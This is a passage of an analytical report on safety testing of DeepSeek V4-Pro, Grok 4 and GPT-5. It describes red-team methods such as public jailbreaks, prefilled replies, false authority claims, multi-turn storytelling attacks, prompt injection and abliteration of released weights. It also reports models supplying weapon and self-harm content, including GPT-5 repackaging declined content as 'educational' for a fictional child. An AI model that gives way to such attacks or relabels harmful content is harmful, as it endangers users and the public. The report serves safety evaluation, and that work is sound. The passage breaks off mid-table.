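FAR.AI published its test of V4-Pro 17 days after the release. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro refused every one of them when FAR.AI asked directly. As *Security Stress Test* reports, FAR.AI then tried three attacks that require little skill:

| Type of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
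|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for an earlier model | 100% | 15 minutes | User's message |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | User's message and system prompt |
| Prefilled response | 99.6% | 150 minutes | User's message, system prompt and start of the reply |

In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the opening of the model's reply and the model continues from there. The lowest success rate for any of the three attacks in any domain was 98%, well above FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak.

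FAR.AI's most successful attack was a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, the previous model. It worked on V4-Pro without any changes. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, which limits their danger, but with this one V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

FAR.AI's post doesn't explain how it graded the answers or how many requests it used, although a rate of 99.6% suggests more than 200. These omissions probably don't matter much with results this lopsided. Stricter grading might have lowered the success rates somewhat, but the conclusion would change only if most of the answers were rejected.

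A published refusal rate of 100% for these direct requests would have been correct but nearly useless for judging what someone with 15 minutes and a social media account could get from the model.

### Why nobody can patch released weights

When OpenAI or Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can change the model or the filter on its servers, and every user gets the change at once. DeepSeek can do the same for customers of its API, but it can't change the copies of V4-Pro on other people's computers, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working. DeepSeek could release corrected weights, but anyone who wanted the flaw would keep the old file, and V4's license lets them share it.

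In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI notes that people who have a model's weights can remove its refusal behavior altogether, for example through abliteration, so they don't need a jailbreak. It therefore treats its jailbreak results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. Better safety training can't stop everyone, but it would still be worth having, since copying a jailbreak prompt from social media takes much less skill than modifying a very large model.

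Flaws in released weights are permanent, but that does not explain why the V3.2 jailbreak worked on V4-Pro, a new model with new weights. The jailbreak was already public, so DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro to resist it before the release. It could also have blocked the jailbreak on its API, where FAR.AI ran the test.

### Missing filters or weak training

DeepSeek reported that adding a filter to R1 cut the rate of unsafe replies to jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%. The downloadable version lacks this filter, which could account for nearly all of the difference between R1 as a download and R1 as a service.

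But V3 without a filter gave unsafe replies to 36.4% of the jailbreak prompts, 49.5 points fewer than R1, so a missing filter doesn't explain the gap. Because DeepSeek built both on the same base model, the difference must come from later training, including the training that taught R1 to reason at length before it answers. The effects of filtering and training shouldn't be added together, because a filter blocks some of the same unsafe replies that better training would prevent.

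This result also makes Cisco's suggestion that R1's training methods had damaged its safety more plausible than it seemed in early 2025. The March 2025 study had counted against the idea, because V3 did worse than R1 on the study's jailbreaks. DeepSeek found that R1 did much worse than V3, and it had no obvious motive to make its flagship model look worse than the older one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and described R1's harmful answers as unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training. Which model does worse evidently depends on the questions and jailbreaks, but R1's training now appears to have contributed to its safety problems.

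An open-weight model can resist public jailbreaks of the kind that defeated R1-0528. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its weights, as it did with DeepSeek's models, and tried 30 public jailbreaks on it. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the malicious requests about cyberattacks. It was far from safe in general, however. It never refused practical tasks to develop software exploits when CAISI stated no malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did.

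FAR.AI tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API, so the lack of a filter in the downloadable version can't explain the results. Either the API had no filter or the filter failed to stop the attacks. Outsiders can't tell which, because DeepSeek describes R1's filter as part of its official services without specifying whether API customers get it. In either case, V4-Pro's training was also weak, since the model refused all of FAR.AI's requests in their plain form but almost none once an attacker added a jailbreak that was already public. DeepSeek could show how much a filter would help by testing V4-Pro with and without one, as it did for R1.

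## Grok 4 with and without its safety instructions

DeepSeek's filter for R1 was a safeguard outside the model. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came to depend on a simpler one, a refusal policy written into the system prompt. In July 2025, before xAI had published any safety figures for Grok 4, outside testers found that the model would help with almost anything. In August, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests in chat. The results differed mostly because the two sides had tested different configurations.

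### A launch without a system card

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Businesses could use it through the API from the first day, at $3 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $15 per million output tokens, according to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*. xAI did not publish a system card.

*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) noted that xAI had promised more than this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities and being open about risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. These tests measure what a model can do, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment. They don't measure whether it will refuse a request, so his answer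 didn't address what outsiders soon found about Grok 4's refusals.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless", and Al-Sibai reported similar criticism from Boaz Barak of OpenAI. Both work for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but anyone could confirm that there was no report.

### The first week of outside tests

*xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the simplest test, which was also one of the earliest. On July 10 and 11, the tester asked Grok 4 for harmful material, avoiding role play, gradual escalation and other established jailbreak techniques and offering at most a flimsy pretext. Grok 4 still gave detailed answers about chemical weapons, a dangerous bacterium, an illegal drug and suicide, and wrote extremist propaganda. It also outlined how to build a nuclear weapon, which the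 tester considered the least serious result because hardly anyone can get the material.

The post gives examples but no success rate, and the tester did not have an expert check whether the technical instructions would work. Its most useful observation is that the summaries of Grok 4's reasoning often show the model identifying a request as dangerous or illegal before answering it anyway. The model could evidently recognize harm but seems to have lacked a rule about how to respond to it.

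On July 15, the tester added that xAI had introduced crude keyword filters for some chemical, biological and self-harm requests, but that the filters stopped none of the methods in the post. The tester spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff the next day and saw no further changes.

Between July 9 and 11, NeuralTrust, a security company in Barcelona, tested Grok 4 over whole conversations. Its researchers combined two known techniques that gradually lead a model toward harmful content without an openly harmful request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack* reported success rates of 67% in getting instructions for an incendiary weapon, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for toxins.

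These percentages probably rest on very few attempts. The researchers chose the objectives by hand from an earlier paper and ran the tests manually. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025), NeuralTrust's own account, gives no attempt counts. Two successes in three tries would produce 67%, one in two 50%, and three in ten 30%. With counts that small, the 95% confidence interval would run from 9% to 99% for the 67% rate and from 7% to 65% for the 30% rate, so the rates could not reliably rank the topics. The test does show that the attack could work on Grok 4 two days after its public release.

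NeuralTrust's account also complicates the claim that Grok 4 had no guardrails at all. The researchers had to start more subtly because their first attempts were too direct and set off the model's safeguards. But they reported no results for simply asking, so it is unclear whether the elaborate attack was necessary.

### SplxAI's three levels of instructions

The most informative of the July tests came from SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for businesses. *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), which SplxAI published on July 14, describes running more than 1,000 attack scenarios with three levels of instructions. At the first level, the model received only the user's message. At the second, it also received a short system prompt of the kind an ordinary software company might write, in this case for a finance chatbot. At the third, it received a version of that prompt strengthened by SplxAI's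 own "hardening" tool.

| Model and instructions | Security score | Safety score | Business alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no system prompt | 33.78% | 18.04% | 0% |
| Grok 4, no system prompt | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0% |
| Grok 4, basic system prompt | 90.74% | 98.81% | 86.18% |
| Grok 4, hardened system prompt | 93.60% | 100% | 98.20% |

Without a system prompt, Grok 4 leaked restricted data and obeyed hostile instructions in more than 99% of prompt injection attempts. Both models scored zero without a system prompt on "business alignment", which measures whether a chatbot stays within its intended role and its owner's policies. Those zeros are probably a product of the test, since neither model had been given a role to stay in.

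If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, the basic prompt cut Grok 4's safety failures from 99.6% to 1.2% and its security failures from 99.7% to 9.3%. Only the instructions changed, while the model, the attacker and the approximate date stayed the same. This is much better evidence of a cause than Cisco had for its suggestion that cheap training may have weakened R1's safety.

SplxAI sells the hardening tool, and its write-up is also an advertisement. The tool rewrites a prompt in response to successful attacks and retests it until the model resists them, so the hardened scores may be a poor guide to how the model handles attacks the tool has not seen. The basic prompt's scores don't have this problem. They also slightly weaken the case for buying the tool, because the basic prompt produced nearly all of the improvement in safety.

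SplxAI's results show that Grok 4 was weaker than GPT-4o when both were tested without a system prompt, though GPT-4o was also weak. They don't show which model would have made the safer finance chatbot, because SplxAI didn't publish scores for GPT-4o with a system prompt.

### What xAI reported in August

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the launch. xAI tested its consumer service and its API with thousands of requests that showed a clear intent to commit serious crimes, in six languages. Another model judged whether Grok 4 had correctly refused. xAI then repeated the test with jailbreaks, placing them either in the user's message or in the system prompt.

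Two public benchmarks covered agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. AgentHarm measures how often a model completes openly malicious tasks. AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can use prompt injection to divert a model from its assigned task. Lower is better for every figure here, and 0.01 means 1%.

| Test | Grok 4 API | Grok 4 consumer service |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, answer rate | 0.00 | 0.00 |
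| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.01 | not tested |
| AgentHarm, answer rate | 0.14 | not reported |
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | 0.02 | not reported |

Grok 4 could have answered some requests and still received a rate of 0.00. In a set of 4,000 requests, for example, as many as 19 answers would round down to zero. The AgentHarm result is less reassuring, since Grok 4 went along with 14% of the malicious tasks even though xAI used the version of the benchmark without jailbreaks.

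xAI measured these rates with a refusal policy in the system prompt, along with a warning to the model about jailbreaks. It also described filters, run by separate models, that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI wrote that the policy made Grok 4 refuse "far more harmful requests" and that the jailbreak warning greatly reduced successful attacks. It must therefore have compared the results with and without these instructions, but it published only the results with them.

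In the card, xAI attributes the tendency to help with serious crimes to "previous generations of Grok", but outsiders had found this problem in Grok 4 itself the month before.

### Why both sets of figures can be true

A language model receives the system prompt and the user's message together, as one text to continue. In July, an API request sent without a system prompt contained only the user's words. Grok 4 had learned to recognize harm during training, judging by the LessWrong test, but its training had not made it refuse reliably, and the request included no instruction to refuse.

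By August, xAI had added the missing rule to the system prompt. xAI observed that Grok 4, a reasoning model, explicitly worked through the policy before answering. That would explain why a few dozen lines of text could have such a large effect. The instructions now specified that danger was a reason to refuse, so the model no longer had to determine whether it was. The filters could also block some requests outright.

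SplxAI's results support this explanation. With a basic system prompt, Grok 4 failed 1.2% of SplxAI's safety tests, close to the 0% to 1% that xAI reported with its own prompt. The two companies used different attacks, so the match may be partly luck, but both companies' figures could be correct.

The system prompt doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, though, because the test requests also differed. xAI's requests showed clear criminal intent, and xAI wrote that Grok 4 refuses only requests with such intent. The LessWrong tester used requests that gave an innocent reason or none at all, which are a harder test. The tester probably used the consumer service, since the post mentions a $30 price and searches of X. If so, Grok 4 had a system prompt in those tests too, but it didn't stop the model from answering, so the prompt's contents matter as well as its presence.

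Roughly a week after the card's date, Grok 4 still answered at least one outside user's plain request about a nerve agent, although it later began to refuse that request. A single answer can't establish a rate, and the user had stated no criminal purpose. But the answer is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that it had deployed filters for chemical weapons.

NeuralTrust's attack developed over a conversation. xAI later described its refusal test as consisting of single-turn requests, so the August figures don't cover such attacks. A better system prompt might have stopped NeuralTrust's attack, but xAI's card contains no evidence either way.

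The July tests found an unreported failure, and xAI changed the product before describing it in the August card. If xAI had published the rates both with and without the system prompt, as DeepSeek later did for R1's filter, readers could have seen how much of Grok 4's safety came from its instructions.

### What the bare API gave a business in July

Without a system prompt, Grok 4 resisted almost none of SplxAI's attacks. Companies that connected it to their software in July without writing one also had no model card in which to check for this weakness. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* called this arrangement "bring your own security".

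An ordinary customer could fix much of this with a short set of instructions. A bank that gave its chatbot such instructions could have expected roughly the results of SplxAI's second test, which were good on harmful content and weaker on security. SplxAI's examples of use at the first level were hobbyists' scripts and badly configured developer accounts.

However, a system prompt written by the customer can't stop a customer who wants a weapon recipe, because that person could open an API account and leave the prompt empty. Only xAI could prevent this, either by training the model to refuse or by adding instructions that customers could not remove.

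The gap mattered because Grok 4, with its safeguards off, outscored human experts on two biology tests. It scored 47% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding errors in biology protocols, compared with 38.4% for experts. On a test of practical virology, it scored 60%, compared with 22.1% for experts. Neither score proves that Grok 4 could help somebody make a weapon, but xAI responded by adding filters rather than arguing that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

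One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that refusals have little to do with the largest risks from AI, which depend on how capable future systems become. Another replied that xAI itself relied on safeguards to prevent biological and chemical misuse. The second commenter seems right about this case, because xAI had made refusals part of its argument that Grok 4 was safe to sell, whether or not they help prevent a more distant catastrophe.

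The US government was among the early customers. SplxAI published its results on the same day that xAI announced Grok for Government and the Defense Department named xAI as one of four companies to receive contracts. FedScoop later reported that a safety team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, had tested Grok 4, and that officials then cleared it for use within the team's guidelines. According to *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, the campaign group Public Citizen's summary of a February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, GSA officials warned that Grok was overly compliant and easy to manipulate, and the Pentagon later approved it for classified use.

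### From Grok 4 Fast to Grok 4.20

xAI closed the empty-prompt gap for its next general model. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, the company described a fixed safety prompt that it places before every conversation. A customer's own system prompt comes after it, and xAI trained the model to follow the customer's instructions only where they don't violate the policy. It also trained Grok 4 Fast on examples of correct refusals. The safety instructions had become part of the product.

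xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 7, 2026, describes a larger change. xAI trained this model to reason about the refusal policy and then used reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests. The table compares the three cards, using the API figures for Grok 4 and the single-agent version of Grok 4.20.

| Model | Harmful requests | With jailbreaks | AgentHarm | AgentDojo |
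|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning on | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning off | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Reasoning made little difference to Grok 4 Fast on these tests. But in Cisco's multi-turn tests of the later Grok 4.1 Fast, turning reasoning on cut the attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5% (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

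The chat figures barely change from one card to the next, but the agent figures for Grok 4.20 are much worse. It completed 30% of AgentHarm's malicious tasks, about twice Grok 4's rate, and a third of prompt injections on AgentDojo succeeded, up from one in 50. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm and said the company would look into further measures, such as real-time monitoring. It did not explain the increase on AgentDojo.

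A change in configuration might account for part of the increase. xAI said that Grok 4's agent results depended on the safety prompt. For Grok 4.20, it wrote that it had tested "the underlying model", at least in chat, and did not mention a safety prompt. If it left the prompt out, Grok 4.20's near-zero answer rates in chat are more impressive than Grok 4's, because they come from training. The poor agent results would then show how much the prompt had improved Grok 4's agent results. If the prompt was still there, Grok 4.20 had become easier to misuse and hijack. xAI could settle this by publishing results with and without the prompt.

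The Grok 4.20 card also contains an automated audit, in which a tool puts several Grok models into detailed scenarios and pressures them to misbehave. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of the agent scenarios and Grok 4 in 16%, a much smaller difference than on AgentHarm. This is consistent with configuration explaining some of the AgentHarm increase, though the audit uses different tasks.

In the audit's chat scenarios, Grok 4 cooperated with misuse 19% of the time and Grok 4.20 did so 14% of the time. Both models answered about 0% of harmful requests in xAI's refusal test. xAI's own tests therefore produced a large gap when it replaced single requests with scenarios designed to pressure the model.

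When the audit used system prompts that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32% of the time, twice Grok 4's rate. xAI called this a side effect of the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. A model that follows its system prompt more closely is easier for a careful business to make safe, but also easier for an attacker to misuse.

### One answer in twenty

On the same day as the Grok 4 card, xAI (2025) published a risk management framework that allowed a model's release only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. They came from an internal set of restricted and harmless questions that the company had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Grok 4 had already been on sale for six weeks, so the rule could not have affected its launch.

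A published limit is better than none, because outsiders can hold a company to it, but this one is hard to check. The answer rates in the Grok 4 card come from a different set of requests, about serious crimes in general, and xAI did not report Grok 4's score on the SecureBio questions. For Grok 4.20, xAI wrote only that its input filter refused "almost all" direct requests about restricted chemistry and biology. That probably means the model met the limit, but xAI gave no figure to confirm it.

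The framework also doesn't specify whether the limit applies to plain questions or questions with a jailbreak. This matters more than the choice of 1 in 20, because a model can pass easily on plain questions and fail almost completely with a jailbreak, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro did.

Even without a jailbreak, a limit of 1 in 20 is not especially strict for weapons questions. If a model answers just under 5% of them, and each outcome is independent, someone who asks 14 different questions has about an even chance of getting at least one answer. One answer may be of little use, since making a weapon takes many steps.

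The limit covers only biology and chemistry, so Grok 4.20's 30% on AgentHarm did not breach it. xAI set no comparable limit for cyberattacks, saying its models were still less capable than human professionals. The framework allowed models to answer restricted requests if they came from trusted customers or if the information was easy to find online.

xAI's record with the framework's other numerical limit gives some reason for doubt. A model was supposed to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that xAI violated the new policy soon after publishing it, with the release of Grok Code Fast 1. That model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern in a model meant for coding, but the framework contained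 no such exception. Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the limit with reasoning off, at 63%, and an added instruction to be truthful brought it down only to 54%.

xAI (2025) kept the 1-in-20 limit when it revised the framework at the end of December, so it was still in force for Grok 4.20. By then it also had some potential legal weight, because California had passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to follow their own safety policies.

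xAI (2026) removed the limit from the version of its framework that took effect on June 30, 2026. It now weighs each risk against tiers whose boundaries it does not give, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Outsiders therefore have no published threshold to compare with their own results, such as the numerous universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found in Grok 4.5. There is a case for the change, since a company that looks only at one score may miss a serious weakness, and the new framework takes account of attacks by human experts, which a fixed list of questions can't replace. But xAI could have added expert testing and kept the numerical limit.

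A week after the new framework took effect, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. Anthropic ranked first with a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute had found a pattern of other large developers weakening their safety commitments too.

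## GPT-5: launch-week jailbreaks and tests on self-harm prompts

OpenAI published a system card when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, which xAI had not done at the launch of Grok 4 a month earlier. At least three outside groups reported jailbreaks within a day. In October, a campaign group reported that GPT-5 had given harmful answers to about half of the group's prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Few of these findings directly contradict a figure from OpenAI. Most concern harms or kinds of conversation that OpenAI's most favorable figures did not cover.

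### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a new method it calls safe-completion. Earlier models learned to refuse harmful requests outright. GPT-5 learned to give the most helpful answer it could within safety limits, so a question about a dangerous subject might get general information but no instructions. OpenAI wrote that this "substantially improves both safety and helpfulness" compared with training a model to refuse. The method also makes the refusal rate a poor measure of safety, because a good reply may be a partial answer. OpenAI instead reports the share of replies that a grading model judges "not unsafe" under its policies.

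OpenAI's system card, as quoted by CyberScoop, described more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, whose priorities included violent attack planning, prompt injection and bioweapons. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* cited an OpenAI spokesperson's figure of about 5,000 hours, which perhaps counted only part of the work. Both figures measure effort, and they mean little unless readers also know what the testers managed to break.

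OpenAI tested resistance to known jailbreaks with a version of StrongReject, an academic test. SC Media reported that GPT-5 did about as well as the older o3 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated October 27, gives scores for the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. That version gave acceptable replies to 92.6% to 96.7% of jailbreak requests, depending on the kind of harm. Scores vary much more on OpenAI's other main test. The table shows the share of acceptable replies for eight of its 13 categories.

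| Category | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Violent crime | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| Nonviolent crime | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

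OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly. That is probably why the August version did worse here than on requests with a jailbreak attached, and it means ordinary users got unsafe replies far less often than the table suggests. The categories may also differ in difficulty, so the table is only rough evidence of where GPT-5 was weakest.

The last two categories did not exist when the August version came out, and OpenAI scored that version on them later. The original card therefore had no figure for how GPT-5 responded to someone showing signs of psychosis. OpenAI disclosed in the card that it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress.

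### Jailbreaks within a day

NeuralTrust, the Barcelona company that had jailbroken Grok 4 in July, used a similar approach on GPT-5. In *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, Jordà (2025) describes a conversation in which the tester gave gpt-5-chat an innocent-looking story and kept asking for more detail until the model described how to make an incendiary weapon. SC Media reported that this took three user messages, and that Tenable, another security company, got instructions for the same weapon in four messages by starting with a historical question.

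Jordà tried one objective by hand and reported one success without the number of attempts, so the test gives no success rate. It also doesn't contradict OpenAI's StrongReject scores, because StrongReject adds a known jailbreak to a request, while NeuralTrust and Tenable built up to their requests over a conversation in which no single message looked alarming. The weapon is crude, and instructions for it are not hard to find elsewhere. Still, three or four messages were enough to get them from GPT-5, which is not much resistance given that OpenAI's testers had made violent attack planning a priority.

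SPLX, which published its Grok 4 test as SplxAI, ran the largest launch-week test. Its *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reports more than 1,000 attack scenarios for each of three configurations similar to those in its Grok 4 test. One successful attack merely disguised the text of a harmful request. Higher scores are better.

| Model and instructions | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
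| GPT-5, no system prompt | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| GPT-5, basic system prompt | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| GPT-5, hardened system prompt | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, no system prompt | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, basic system prompt | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| GPT-4o, hardened system prompt | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

These scores are hard to interpret. SPLX gives no attack success rate and no formula for the overall score, which is not a simple average of the parts. With the hardened prompt, GPT-5's four part scores, including 100 for trustworthiness, average about 69, but its overall score is 55. In July, SPLX had given GPT-4o without a system prompt a security score of 33.78%. In August that score was 81.95, and it fell to 52.37 when GPT-4o received safety instructions, which should have raised it. Something in the security test had probably changed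 or gone wrong.

The safety scores look steadier, since GPT-4o without a system prompt scored 18.04% in July and 20.06% in August. GPT-5's safety scores were lower than GPT-4o's in all three configurations, and by nearly 40 points with basic instructions, whereas OpenAI had found the two models comparable on StrongReject. One possible reason for the difference is that SPLX's scoring penalized the partial answers that safe-completion encourages. SPLX would need to publish some of the replies for anyone to check this.

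SPLX is also unclear about whose basic prompt it used, describing it in one place as a minimal, generic safety instruction and in another as OpenAI's own. If the prompt was generic, the middle row shows what a business might get by writing a few lines of its own, and is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

A later article from United Nations University reported that GPT-5 without safety layers had failed 89% of SPLX's security tests. That figure seems to come from subtracting the overall score of 11 from 100, but the overall score covers hallucinations and off-topic answers as well as security. GPT-5's score for security alone was 2.26.

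OpenAI did not dispute the jailbreaks in its reply to SC Media. A spokesperson said the company takes steps to reduce malicious use and is "continually improving safeguards".

### The study of 120 prompts

The attackers in August deliberately worked around GPT-5's safeguards. In October the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online harms, published *The Illusion of AI Safety*, a study of a different danger, that GPT-5 might give harmful answers to vulnerable people. CCDH researchers sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 replies (53%) and GPT-4o in 52 (43%).

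According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), CCDH concluded that safe-completion protects users less well than refusal did and urged European regulators to act. The evidence for that comparison is weak. If each model answered each prompt once, the true rate of harmful replies could plausibly be from 43% to 62% for GPT-5 and from 34% to 53% for GPT-4o. Since both models got the same prompts, the difference of 11 replies would be statistically significant only if the models disagreed on no more than about 25 of the 120. *Fake friend* (2025), an earlier CCDH study with different prompts, counted 638 harmful replies out of 1,200 (53%) from GPT-4o, so changing the prompts seems to affect the rate about as much as changing the model.

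Even a real difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o wouldn't show that safe-completion caused it, because the models differ in many other ways. OpenAI had compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3 and had also run controlled experiments, which better isolate the effect of a training method. But those experiments don't settle what happened on the subjects CCDH tested. The finding that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to roughly half of CCDH's prompts is better supported and more important than the ranking of the two models.

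Quinn also reported that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. That gap is far too large to be chance, but it may mostly reflect GPT-5's habit of ending replies with an offer of more help. In a related CCDH test from September, GPT-5 ended one reply about extreme dieting by offering a safe and nutritious plan instead. Whether such an offer does harm depends on what is being offered, which a simple count doesn't measure.

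CCDH's definition of harmful matters more. In its September test, described in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, CCDH counted a reply as harmful if it contained instructions, encouragement or information that could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder, or if it presented such behavior as positive or normal. If the researchers applied a similar rule to the 120 prompts, their standard was strict, because a reply containing dangerous information could fail even if it also contained warnings. Quinn's account suggests that this happened, since CCDH called GPT-5's warnings a token gesture and complained that they often appeared right beside the risky content.

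In CCDH's September test, researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old and sometimes claimed that the material was for a presentation when GPT-5 did not comply at first. GPT-5 would then decline the request as worded but supply much the same content labeled as educational or fictional. This is hard to defend as a safe completion for a child. CCDH reported the 20 worst replies to OpenAI. After two weeks, it had received one response, which did not identify the reply it was about.

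OpenAI's own August figures were much lower. GPT-5 Instant gave unsafe replies to 12.6% of OpenAI's test prompts that stated an intent to self-harm and 19.5% of those that asked for instructions. These rates don't conflict with CCDH's 53%, because the prompts and standards differed. CCDH's rate also covers eating disorders and substance abuse. OpenAI had reported no separate figures for those subjects, so CCDH had none to contradict.

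The researchers' rate may also depend on whether they tested GPT-5 through ChatGPT or the API. MLex's summary refers to GPT-5 as integrated into ChatGPT, where OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to safer models. If the researchers used the API instead, they tested the model with fewer protections than ChatGPT's users had. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) later compared the two routes and found that the same multi-turn attacks succeeded 62% of the time through OpenAI's API and 38% in the ChatGPT app. But the app mostly ran a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the app's protections from that of the change of model.

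### OpenAI's October figures for users in distress

OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on October 3, eleven days before CCDH published its report. Around the time of the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions. On October 27, OpenAI published figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which does not mention CCDH.

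OpenAI's automated graders judged how often the August and October versions of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in difficult conversations. The rate rose from 77% to 91% in more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, and from 27% to 92% in more than 1,000 about psychosis and other severe symptoms. OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies in real conversations fell by about 65% in both areas.

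The test results and the estimates from real use agree well on self-harm. The test score rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%. On severe symptoms, failures fell by about 90% in the test but by only 65% in real use. OpenAI's choice of test cases may explain this gap. If a company collects conversations that its current model handles badly, that model will score badly almost by definition, and the next one is likely to do better even if it is only a little safer. The estimate from real use is more trustworthy, although OpenAI cautions that such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

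Clinicians also found that the October version gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on self-harm and suicide, and 39% fewer on severe symptoms. OpenAI gives no such comparison for the August version, which CCDH is more likely to have tested, given the publication date. GPT-5 could therefore have been worse than GPT-4o before the update, as CCDH found, and better afterward, as OpenAI reported.

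The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so two sensible graders could get noticeably different failure rates from the same replies. This disagreement alone probably couldn't account for the difference between OpenAI's 23% and CCDH's 53%, but together with different prompts and a stricter rule it might.

Safeguards are known to be less reliable in long conversations. In a separate post about users in crisis, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards for these conversations, and that its filter had sometimes let content through because it rated the content as less serious than it was. OpenAI later estimated that its newest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. CCDH's 53% is a rate per reply, so it can't be used to test that claim.

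Outsiders kept finding problems after the October update. OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that British psychologists posing as patients found that the model reinforced delusional thinking and missed signs of a crisis. If they used the October version, their findings cast some doubt on OpenAI's 92% figure, though a few worrying conversations can't disprove a rate. In the 2026 audit, Steel and colleagues pushed several chatbots for material that would encourage a child to self-harm. OpenAI's API, by then running GPT-5.3, produced usable text promoting an eating disorder in two of six attempts, while Claude refused every time. Six attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but Claude's refusals suggest that a developer can prevent this kind of failure.

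For GPT-5.1, the next version, OpenAI reported no clear change on self-harm for the Instant model and an improvement for the reasoning model, both with low statistical confidence.

### Ten minutes or five hours

Xander Davies leads the UK AI Security Institute team that attacks models' safeguards, and worked with OpenAI on GPT-5. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December talk, Davies (2025) measured safeguards by how long the team took to find a universal jailbreak. Davies called this a rough measure but offered three comparisons.

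| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
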